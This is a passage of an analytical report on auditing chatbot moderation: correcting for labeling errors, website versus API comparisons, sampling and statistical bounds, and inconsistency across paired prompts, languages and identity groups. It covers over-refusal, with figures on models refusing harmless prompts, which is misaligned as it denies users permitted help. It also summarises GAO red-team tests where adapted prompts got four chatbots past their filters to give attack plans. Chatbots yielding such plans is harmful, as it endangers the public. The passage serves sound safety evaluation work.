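Human judgment is the usual standard of comparison, but people also struggle to classify partial answers. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two people labeled 500 samples and agreed on 95.8 percent of them. They agreed on 97 percent of refusals but only 49 percent of partial refusals. The overall figure is high mostly because so many of the replies were plain refusals. In Li and colleagues' paper, two authors agreed perfectly about compliance, but they had refined their rules through three rounds of practice, and outsiders might not do as well.

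### Correcting for labeling errors

If an auditor knows how often a labeler makes mistakes, simple algebra can remove their average effect. Sensitivity is the share of true blocks that the labeler flags. Specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate combines true blocks that the labeler caught with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

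Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 12 percent of replies as blocks, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then

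(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 0.093

or about 9.3 percent. Out of 1,000 replies, about 93 are blocks, of which the classifier catches 75. It also flags 45 of the 907 other replies, for a total of 120. The observed rate is too high even though the classifier misses a fifth of all blocks, because there are so many more ordinary replies for it to get wrong. With these error rates, the observed figure is too high whenever the true rate is below 20 percent and too low whenever it is above. A chatbot that blocked nothing would still appear to block 5 percent.

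The auditor must estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the figures above came from 1,000 test replies, plus 100 blocks and 100 other replies that people had checked. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 15 percent. An auditor who ignored the labeling errors would report 12 percent, plus or minus 2 points. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so it would help to have people check more of the replies that are not blocks.

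Those checked replies need to resemble the ones in the audit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) warns that error rates measured on a convenience sample can make the correction wrong, for example when the labeler makes more errors on high-risk content. A classifier that works well on blunt refusals may do badly in an audit with many soft ones.

Comparisons are safer than absolute rates if the labeler makes the same kinds of error on both sides. The false alarms then cancel out, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows in its own setting:

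observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With the classifier above, a true gap of 8 percentage points would appear as 6. The gap shrinks but keeps its direction, as long as the labeler does better than chance.

This protection disappears when the classifier's error rates differ. Suppose a chatbot blocks 10 percent of prompts both on its website and through its API, but adds more disclaimers on the website. If the classifier's sensitivity is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for API replies and 0.85 for website replies, the observed block rates will be 12.5 percent for the API and 21.5 percent for the website, a 9-point gap due entirely to labeling errors.

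Applying one correction to both sides would not fix this and can make it worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions and found that the AI judges graded one model's answers much less reliably than the other's. A shared correction reversed the apparent difference between the models, with high statistical confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each system. The correction is also unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to only slightly more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

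### Comparing a website with an API

These problems affect the most direct comparison so far of moderation on chatbot websites and APIs. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 English statements and questions about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other sensitive topics such as drugs. One question asked what happened in Tiananmen Square. In one week in October 2025, they sent each item to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, once through each chatbot's website and once through its API, and collected 400 responses.

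The researchers then compared the website and API replies to each item. Judges decided which reply was "more moderated", or whether both were equally moderated or neither was. They counted warnings and missing detail as moderation, as well as refusals, so the results are not block rates. Two of the authors judged the pairs together, while GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them separately. The team also tried to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every attempt.

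| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

GPT-4o judged the website reply more moderated than the API reply in 18 percent of pairs for both chatbots. It judged the API reply more moderated in 9 percent of Gemini pairs and 13 percent of ChatGPT pairs. The paper's abstract wrongly describes these figures as the shares of each interface's responses that were moderated. GPT-4o also judged both replies equally moderated in 66 percent of Gemini pairs and 56 percent of ChatGPT pairs, so it found moderation in 84 percent of Gemini's website replies and 75 percent of its API replies, and in 74 percent of ChatGPT's website replies and 69 percent of its API replies.

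The researchers also used a classifier that labeled each reply on its own, taken from their earlier study of moderation across languages and locations. It marked 82 percent of website replies and 58 percent of API replies as moderated. It flagged ChatGPT's replies more often on the website (86 percent, compared with 26 percent through the API), but Gemini's more often through the API (89 percent, compared with 78 percent on the website).

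Human and AI judges barely agreed about individual pairs. GPT-4o's kappa with the two authors was 0.18 for Gemini and 0.15 for ChatGPT. Claude's was 0.24 for Gemini and only 0.04 for ChatGPT. On the ChatGPT pairs, Claude and the authors gave the same verdict 14 percent of the time, when their overall habits would have produced about 10.5 percent by chance:

(0.14 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105) ≈ 0.04

More than half of the judges' sharpest disagreements were about replies that combined real information with cautions. Some judges treated the cautions as moderation, and others as responsible context.

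The study is better evidence for the direction of the difference between the website and the API than for its size. All three judges found more moderation on the website for both chatbots, but the gap ranged from 2 to 73 percentage points. With so little agreement about what counts as moderation, there is no good reason to choose one of these numbers. Correcting for labeling errors can't help until people agree on how to determine the true label.

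It is even uncertain which interface is more cautious. If neither were, a split at least as uneven as Gemini's 6 to 4 would occur about three times in four, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 about one time in eight. Only Claude's results are far beyond what chance would produce. The three judges all read the same replies, so their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations. The prompts to the AI judges also labeled each reply, apparently with the name of the interface it came from, which could have influenced their choices. The case is stronger for ChatGPT than for Gemini because the classifier agrees with the judges on ChatGPT but not on Gemini.

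The design leaves other explanations open. Lipphardt and colleagues collected one reply per item from each interface, so they can't separate a lasting difference between the interfaces from the ordinary variation between repeated answers. They also told the chatbots to act as an expert at responding to statements. They put this instruction in the system prompt when they used the API, but had to paste it into the user's message on the website. A model may treat the same words differently in those two places, and the website presumably had its own system prompt.

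ChatGPT's website replies were also about twice as long as its API replies, while Gemini's API replies were about a third longer than its website replies. Longer replies have more room for both detail and disclaimers, so the judges may have made different errors on each interface. The researchers acknowledge that they had no harmless statements for comparison. Without those, nobody can tell whether the website replies were more cautious on sensitive topics or just different on every topic.

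### When partial answers replace refusals

Labeling is becoming harder because companies are training models to refuse less bluntly. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which introduced the approach used in GPT-5, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person could be planning a celebration or building explosives. Older training pushed the model to either answer or refuse based on the person's apparent intent. The new training rewards it for being as helpful as possible while keeping its answer safe. According to the accompanying research paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), GPT-5 refused outright less often than OpenAI's earlier o3 model, and more often redirected the user safely or gave a partial answer without usable details.

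Refusal counts can mislead when a newer model gives partial answers to requests that an older one would have refused or answered in full. For example, an old model might refuse 30 out of 100 borderline requests and answer the other 70 in full, while its successor refuses 10, answers 25 in part and answers 65 in full. An auditor who counts only refusals would report that blocking fell by two-thirds, but the number of requests not answered in full rose from 30 to 35. Whether the new model is more restrictive depends on how useful the partial answers are, which neither count measures.

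Partial answers are common. Nine of the 18 frontier models that Weidener and colleagues studied tended to give hedged, partial help with prompts about the most dangerous organisms, and a simple count of refusals does not show this. Li and colleagues found that 39 percent of refusals included a safe alternative, such as general information on the subject. They counted these replies as refusals because the model had not done the task, but another auditor might count some of them as partial answers.

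An auditor who wants to track a filter over several years should keep every raw reply and relabel the whole collection whenever the labeling rule or the labeler changes. Including some tasks whose complete answers are easy to recognize also helps. For example, when Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia texts, anyone could compare a reply with the original to see whether any text was missing.

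## Proving a failure, estimating a rate, showing an absence

Even if every reply is labeled perfectly, the claims an audit can support about a filter depend on how the auditor chose the prompts. One failure proves that the filter can fail. Estimating how often it fails requires prompts drawn from a defined population, and no number of blocked prompts can prove that it never fails.

### The GAO tests

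In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies that run them. It randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released in November, reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

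In every test, the safety filters refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past them. Brinsa (2026) gives more details of the procedure in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report. The investigators used individual consumer accounts, so the results describe the public products and not the API. They started with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four chatbots, and succeeded only once they began adapting their requests to each chatbot's answers. They planned to end a test when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

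A chatbot can invent instructions that look dangerous but don't work, so GAO also had to check what it received. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO did this through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. GAO found some mistakes, such as misplaced roads, and acknowledged that it could not verify every step. But the plans didn't have to be flawless to show that each of the four products had, at least once, given a tester seriously harmful information that its filters should have withheld.

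GAO did not publish its prompts or reveal which chatbot produced which plan. That was sensible for safety, but readers must therefore trust GAO's account. Anthropic accepted that someone persistent enough can extract harmful material from a chatbot but told GAO it could not verify the findings, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

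FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models. The tests can't support a ranking in any case. GAO assigned the scenarios at random, so it couldn't give a chatbot the one in which it expected that chatbot to do worst. But each chatbot faced only one scenario, once, so even with each result matched to a named chatbot, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the chatbot or the scenario.

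All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it works on safety with each release. These replies don't contradict the finding, which is about what the products did in spring 2026. To find out whether the filters are better now, someone would have to test them again.

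### What the tests leave open about frequency

The tests give a little information about how often a determined investigator succeeds. If such attempts worked less than 5 percent of the time on a given chatbot, GAO's single attempt would have had less than a 1-in-20 chance of working. One success is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is at least 5 percent, but it isn't enough to tell whether the rate is 10 percent or 100 percent.

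Four successes in four attempts are stronger evidence of the average success rate across the chatbots. If the attempts were independent, an average below 47 percent would have produced four successes less than 5 percent of the time, since 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.05. But the investigators may have learned things in one test that helped them in the next.

These figures describe investigators like GAO's, with hours to spend on each chatbot. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, said that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The tests show that this is possible, but not how many people without the investigators' skill or patience would manage it. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests also don't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, because ordinary users weren't in the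 sample.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI said in a letter to GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy expectations. That is a failure rate of 0.9 percent per response. But ChatGPT failed the only test it was given, so its failure rate per test was 100 percent. The second figure is more relevant to the danger, because an attacker needs only one useful answer and can ignore the refusals. Neither figure estimates how ChatGPT behaves in general, since the investigators chose each request to get past the filter.

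Representatives of a company that FedScoop does not name made a similar count of more than 300 prompts. About a third led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections toward something less harmful. The block rate was therefore about one-third or two-thirds, depending on whether redirections count as blocks. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators had still obtained the information they wanted. Both sides were right, because the failure Walsh described is consistent with the rates the company reported.

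Some of the enforcement came after the tests. One company suspended the investigators' account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error had caused the deletions. An auditor who looked only at the final state of those conversations might have recorded the answers as blocked, although the investigators had already read them.

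### Choosing a population

An earlier test of similar requests did produce rates. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios of violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, the security association ASIS reports. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

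Claude's record in that test is consistent with its failure in GAO's, because a filter can block most requests on a fixed list and still fail when someone spends hours trying to get past it. The campaign group's test is better for comparing chatbots, because all ten faced the same scenarios. But those scenarios weren't a random sample of the requests violent people send, so the results don't show what share of real attackers would get help.

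Auditors can choose a population of prompts in three main ways. The simplest is to use a fixed list, but the block rate then applies only to that list. Another is to define a larger set, such as every combination of 500 topics and 40 kinds of request, and test a random sample of it. A random sample of real requests would be the most informative, but outsiders can't draw one, and donated conversations come only from people willing to share them.

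An audit's reported block rate can depend more on the mix of prompts than on the filter. Suppose a filter blocks 2 percent of questions about the history of poisons and 40 percent of questions about how poisons work. An auditor who asks equal numbers of both will report a block rate of 21 percent. One who asks nine history questions for every question about how poisons work will report 5.8 percent. Both figures can be accurate, and a newspaper could present either as the rate at which the chatbot blocks questions about poisons. Reporting the two rates separately is usually better because it lets readers apply their own weights.

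### Why 1,000 probes may be worth 149

Auditors often produce a large sample by writing a few dozen topics and having a language model paraphrase each one many times. This gives them less information than the same number of unrelated probes would. If a filter blocks one question about nerve agents, it will probably block a reworded version too, so the second result adds little to the first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between topics. At ρ = 0, the topic has no bearing on the outcome, and every paraphrase is as informative as a new topic. At ρ = 1, all paraphrases of a topic get the same result, so one of each would have been enough. With m paraphrases per topic, the number of independent probes that would give an equally precise estimate is

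effective sample size = total probes / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 50 topics, 20 paraphrases of each and ρ = 0.3, this is

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149

If the filter blocked 20 percent of the 1,000 probes, an auditor who treated the probes as independent would report a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 6.4 points. The auditor could therefore consider a 5-point difference between two chatbots well established when it could be due to chance.

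More paraphrases hardly help, but more topics do. These designs all assume that ρ is 0.3:

| Topics | Paraphrases of each | Total probes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 165 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 769 |

Ten times as many paraphrases of the same 50 topics would add the equivalent of only 16 independent probes. The effective sample cannot exceed 50 / 0.3, or about 167, however many paraphrases the auditor sends. Spreading the original 1,000 probes over 500 topics would increase the effective sample fivefold, though someone would have to write the extra topics.

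Auditors can estimate ρ from their own results by comparing block rates across topics. If the overall block rate is 20 percent and the paraphrases are independent, the topic rates should have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, because each is based on only 20 probes. At ρ = 0.3 the standard deviation would be about 23 points, with many topics never blocked and others blocked most of the time.

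The same correction applies to other groups of related probes. Repeats of an identical prompt are usually even more alike than paraphrases. Weidener and colleagues collected 13,389 replies from only 141 prompts, so we learn much less from them about protein research in general than we would from replies to 13,389 different questions. Probes sent from one account or within one conversation may also be blocked or answered together, especially if the company has started to treat that account as suspicious.

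### What zero failures can establish

Suppose an auditor sends 300 forbidden requests, chosen independently from a defined population, and the filter blocks them all. The best single estimate of the failure rate is zero, but a filter with a low failure rate could easily have produced the same result. If the true failure rate is f, the chance that all 300 probes end in blocks is (1 − f) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

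(1 − f)^300 = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The auditor can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, in the sense that a filter with a higher rate would have passed the test less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of probes gives approximately this limit, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

Even with a bound of 1 percent, a chatbot that received a million such requests could give almost 10,000 harmful answers. A filter that failed once in 1,000 requests would pass the 300-probe test about 74 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 independent probes without a failure, and the filter might well change before the auditor finished sending them.

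Related probes weaken the bound further. For 1,000 clean probes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent if they are all independent. If they consist of 20 paraphrases of each of 50 topics, and the correlation within topics (ρ) is 0.3, the bound is roughly 2 percent. The auditor can't estimate ρ from these results because every probe has the same outcome. They have to use a value from another study or, more cautiously, count only the 50 topics, which gives a bound of 5.8 percent. Mislabeling even one harmful answer as a refusal could also make a record that contains a failure look clean.

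A single failure among the 300 independent probes would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent. But it would disprove the claim that the filter never fails, and no number of later blocks could make that claim true for that version of the product.

### Searching for failures

The 1 percent bound limits the average of 1 − p over the prompts that the auditor could have drawn, where p is the probability of a block. An attacker looks for any request with a low p, whatever the average, and can keep searching until they find one.

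Even random attempts can find a failure. If one forbidden request in 1,000 gets through, someone who sends them at random has a 26 percent chance of success within 300 attempts, 63 percent within 1,000 and 95 percent within about 3,000. Repeating a single request can also work, because a chatbot's responses vary. If the filter blocks a request 99 percent of the time, sending it 100 times gives a 63 percent chance of at least one answer. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the company does not suspend the account, which it may well do.

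A person who learns from each refusal should need far fewer attempts. Worse, they may use kinds of request missing from the auditor's population. A larger sample from the same population would never include those requests, so it would shrink the bound without making it more relevant to this attacker.

If GAO's investigators had stopped after their prewritten prompts, they could have reported that all four chatbots blocked every prompt. That report would have been accurate, but badly misleading about what a persistent person could obtain. Even if the investigators had reached their limit of 24 working hours without success, they would have shown only that one team found no way past the filters in that time.

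GAO encountered the same problem in its 2018 report on the cybersecurity of US weapons. It concluded that the Defense Department probably knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities in its systems because testing had been limited. According to CyberScoop, a weapon system in one test that GAO reviewed kept out remote users but not insiders. A test that imitated only remote attackers would have missed that weakness.

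An auditor can put a statistical bound on how often determined attackers succeed by sampling testers instead of prompts. If 59 testers worked independently for up to 24 hours each and none succeeded, the auditor could conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 5 percent of similar testers would succeed under the same conditions. This would take up to 1,416 hours of skilled work. The bound would not cover people with more skill or time, or anyone who later learned a new technique.

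The companies don't promise perfect filters. Anthropic told GAO that it assumes any single protection can be defeated, so it uses several layers. Months before the covert tests, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. The failures in four leading products are consistent with that conclusion but cannot prove it for products GAO did not test.

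### The share of blocks that are correct

People who complain about over-blocking often want to know what share of a chatbot's blocks are mistakes. An outsider can't calculate this, even with excellent estimates of how often the filter blocks harmful and harmless prompts, because the answer also depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful requests are.

Consider a filter that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones, in a product where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful and the filter blocks 950 of them. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. The share of blocks that are correct is

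950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.087

or under 9 percent. More than nine blocks in ten are mistakes, although the filter makes the right decision about 99 percent of all requests. With the same filter, the share changes dramatically with the base rate:

| Harmful requests | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

An auditor cannot tell which row applies by sending more probes, because the auditor decides how many of the probes are harmful. In the campaign group's test of violent scenarios, for example, the supposed users were all planning attacks. Only the company has the real requests needed to estimate the base rate, and even it would need people to review a sample of them, including some that the filter let through.

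It might seem that a company could solve the problem by publishing its overall block rate, which is 1.094 percent in this example. An outsider could then work backward:

base rate = (overall block rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the exact figures, this correctly gives 0.00094 / 0.94, or 1 in 1,000. But the calculation depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the auditor estimated the false alarm rate as 1.05 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be less than half the true base rate. At 1.1 percent, it would be negative. Measuring the false alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 150,000 independent harmless probes, and they would have to resemble the harmless requests people send.

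A low share of correct blocks does not by itself show that a filter is badly designed. Whether stopping 950 harmful requests justifies inconveniencing 9,990 people depends on what those requests could lead to. The tradeoff may be reasonable for biological weapons and absurd for mild profanity. But the public can't judge it without knowing roughly how many harmless requests the company blocks for each harmful one.

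The company could find this out by having people review a random sample of blocked requests, without estimating the base rate. If 8.7 percent of the blocks were correct, 400 reviews would measure the share to within about 3 percentage points. Le Pochat and colleagues were able to do something similar for Facebook from outside, with 300 flagged ads, because Facebook's public archive showed which ads it had flagged. Chatbot users' blocked requests are private, so an outside reviewer would need a sample from the company, with personal details removed, and some assurance that the company had chosen it at random.

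## Inconsistent treatment of similar requests

Outsiders can test whether a chatbot blocks one request more readily than another just like it, even though they can't calculate what share of its blocks are mistakes. A typical complaint includes two screenshots, one of the chatbot writing a joke about men and one of it declining to write the same joke about women. The screenshots show that the outcomes differed once, but not that the chatbot would treat the two requests differently if someone sent them again.

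A filter is inconsistent when it is more likely to block one of two requests that its stated policy treats alike. Two requests can also get different outcomes by chance when the filter is equally likely to block both, but repeated testing can rule this out. A real difference in the probability of blocking may still be justified by context. For example, a chatbot may be more likely to give a drug dose to a nurse than to a 13-year-old, for a reason that its policy may well recognize. To rule out such a justification, an auditor has to read the policy, which may not cover the case.

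### Matched pairs and repeated probes

A matched pair is two prompts that differ in only one feature, such as requests for a toast at a Catholic friend's wedding and at a Muslim friend's wedding. Experiments that put names like Emily and Lakisha on résumés used the same idea. Since the rest of the prompt is the same, a consistent difference in the responses must come from the words the auditor changed.

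One run of each prompt says very little about a particular pair. Two runs of an identical prompt disagree if the system blocks only the first or only the second, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If an unbiased chatbot independently blocked each of two wedding toasts, one for each religion, 75 percent of the time, it would appear to favor one religion in 37.5 percent of single comparisons. This figure peaks at 50 percent when the chatbot blocks each toast half the time, and falls to about 2 percent when it blocks each one 99 percent of the time. Screenshots of single comparisons are therefore most misleading for borderline requests, which are usually the ones that interest auditors most.

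Auditors can solve this by repeating each request many times. If the true block rates are 75 percent for one toast and 50 percent for the other, an auditor needs nearly 60 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Repeats can also reveal inconsistency that an average hides. A filter might be stricter about Catholics in half of the pairs and about Muslims in the other half, so that the overall block rates are equal. To catch this, the auditor can compare how often the two versions disagree with each other and how often repeats of the same version disagree. With block probabilities pA and pB, the algebra works out neatly:

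disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = (pA − pB)²

If pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.4, the two versions disagree 58 percent of the time, while repeats of the same version disagree 33 percent of the time on average. The gap is 0.25, which is the square of the difference between pA and pB. Squares are never negative, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel out.

### How much chatbots vary on their own

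Disagreement between replies to the same prompt provides a noise baseline for comparing replies to similar prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, sent 20 times each, with an AI judge sorting the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts changed category at least once. The runs used four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, 5 to 12 percent of prompts changed category across five runs. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the models.

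The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Almost 90 percent of the copyright requests gave unstable results, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. An auditor therefore can't use a noise baseline measured on one topic for another.

Commercial models also treat identical requests inconsistently. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers took harmless prompts that a model had refused once and sent each of them four more times. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave mixed results on 105 of 774 such prompts (14 percent), Claude Opus 5 on 30 of 354 (8 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 of 568 (under 2 percent). The counts exclude blocks by separate filters. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 refused an identical prompt in 6 of 20 runs and, in a later round, in 3 of 20, sometimes even at temperature 0. The difference between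 the two rounds could easily be chance, so these totals don't by themselves show that OpenAI had loosened the filter.

Models also treat similar requests inconsistently outside the laboratory. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) found that, in logs of real conversations, the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered near-identical prompts.

Totals are much steadier than individual results. When Li and colleagues collected replies from 13 models to a new set of 262 prompts, the overall refusal patterns hardly changed. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about average treatment from many pairs of similar requests, even if the result for any one pair is unreliable.

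### A test on 200 pairs

Suppose an auditor sends both versions of 200 matched pairs, once each, with these results:

| | Version B blocked | Version B answered |
|---|---|---|
| Version A blocked | 40 | 22 |
| Version A answered | 8 | 130 |

The 170 pairs with the same outcome don't show which version the filter blocks more. If the filter treats the versions alike, each of the other 30 pairs is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 1.6 percent of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. The estimated difference in block rates is (22 − 8) / 200, or 7 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points.

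Pairing makes the test more sensitive. An auditor who ignored the pairing would treat the block rates of 31 and 24 percent as results from two separate samples of 200. The margin of error for the difference would then be almost 9 points, so the 7-point difference would be inconclusive.

Single runs are enough here because chance disagreements are equally likely to go either way. But the test doesn't show which of the 22 pairs the filter really treats differently. If 40 of the 200 pairs were borderline, with p = 0.75 for both versions, chance alone would produce about 15 of the 30 disagreements. A newspaper that printed one of the 22 as an example could easily pick a pair the filter treats equally.

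The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, so 200 pairs written around ten topics would provide much less evidence than 200 independent pairs. An auditor who tests 20 different features should expect about one to pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance.

### Languages and locations

The broadest study of inconsistency between languages and countries is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They assembled 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and general dangers, translated them to cover 13 languages, and tested 15 models. They reached eight of the models through the companies' APIs, using virtual private networks (VPNs) to make the requests appear to come from 12 countries. Testing every combination would have cost too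 much, but they collected more than 700,000 replies.

They counted explicit refusals separately from "soft moderation", which included evasions, partial answers and heavy disclaimers.

| Language | Explicit refusals | Soft moderation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 13.3% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| Zulu | 8.9% | 24.9% | 33.8% |

The paper's abstract highlights the figures for soft refusals, which are evasive replies that users might not have recognized as refusals. The rate of these was 74 percent higher in Zulu than in German. The total refusal rate was only 22 percent higher in Zulu, and German had the most explicit refusals of any language.

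A translated prompt may not be a true match for the original, because even an accurate translation can be ruder or vaguer. The researchers wrote the statements in English and translated them by machine, using DeepL for German and Google Translate for Zulu, which DeepL did not support. Native speakers checked the translations and made only minor edits, so gross errors are unlikely, but a statement may still be more offensive in one language than in the other. Comparing each Zulu statement with a second, independent translation would have shown how much word choice matters within one language.

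The labels are a bigger worry because the labelers disagreed widely. Gemini and ChatGPT each found soft moderation in about 16 percent of replies, while the researchers' own classifier found it in 54 percent. In one example, the classifier counted a reply as moderated because the chatbot disagreed with a hateful statement about gay people. If these labelers made more mistakes on Zulu replies than on German ones, that would account for part of the gap between the languages.

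The evidence about location is weaker still. Requests from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0 percent against an average of 29.8 percent, but this may reflect which companies offer their models in Russia more than how they treat Russian users. Only three of the eight online models were available there. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated the most replies overall (38.4 percent), but not GPT-4.1, which moderated the fewest (20.6 percent). Even if these two models behaved identically everywhere, a country with both would average 29.5 percent and a country with only Claude would average 38.4 percent.

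Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50 percent of the time when queried from India, about 35 percent from Germany and about 29 percent from Brazil. These gaps are large, but Lipphardt and colleagues sent each query only once, and up to half of the statements in each set were drawn at random and could differ between locations. This result is also one of the most striking among hundreds of combinations of model and topic, and the largest gaps in a collection that size are usually partly due to chance.

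A company may treat a researcher using a VPN differently from a local resident. A request sent through a server in Mumbai lacks an Indian customer's phone number, payment card and account history. If the company sets its rules by the country of the account, a VPN test could find no difference even though residents face different rules. The test could also find a difference that no resident experiences if the company distrusts VPN traffic. Paying people in each country to send the prompts from their own accounts would be slower but much more convincing.

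The researchers also chose statements that were likely to trigger moderation. The comparison is still fair because every language faced similar provocations, but it overstates how much the gap would matter in everyday use. Suppose one language has a block rate 10 percentage points higher than another's on provocative requests, these make up 2 percent of all requests, and the rest are treated equally. The difference across all requests would be 0.2 percentage points.

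Speakers of a less common language could get more evasions on legitimate questions and still have less protection from dangerous answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual testing exercise, found that safeguards against harmful answers were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. An auditor who tests only legitimate requests or only harmful ones would miss one of these two problems.

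### Text about identity groups

Moderation classifiers are easier to audit than chatbots because they return a flag or a score instead of prose. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran about 567,000 texts through five moderation systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Google's Jigsaw unit, and Meta. The texts ranged from online comments to plot summaries of films and television shows. The researchers tagged them for nine identity groups and looked only at texts that the systems should have allowed. For systems that return a flag, they measured

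speech suppression = false alarm rate for the group / overall false alarm rate

A value of 2 means a system wrongly flags acceptable text about the group twice as often as acceptable text in general. Most of the five systems had values of 2 or 3 for at least one group, and all five were harsher on text about non-Christian religions. Jigsaw's system did best, and its highest value for any group was 1.58.

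Ratios can make small problems look large. On the texts most like AI-generated stories, OpenAI's false alarm rate for content about men was 5.05 times its overall rate, compared with 2.96 times for Anthropic's. But Anthropic's system wrongly flagged about 25 percent of that content and OpenAI's only about 15 percent, because OpenAI's overall false alarm rate was much lower. A screenwriter would probably care more about how often a system wrongly flags content than about the ratio.

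The result for men also shows why real texts make poor matched pairs. Many of the wrongly flagged summaries contained violence. If films about men are more violent than other films, a filter that reacts only to violence will flag their summaries more often. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute these flags to identity alone.

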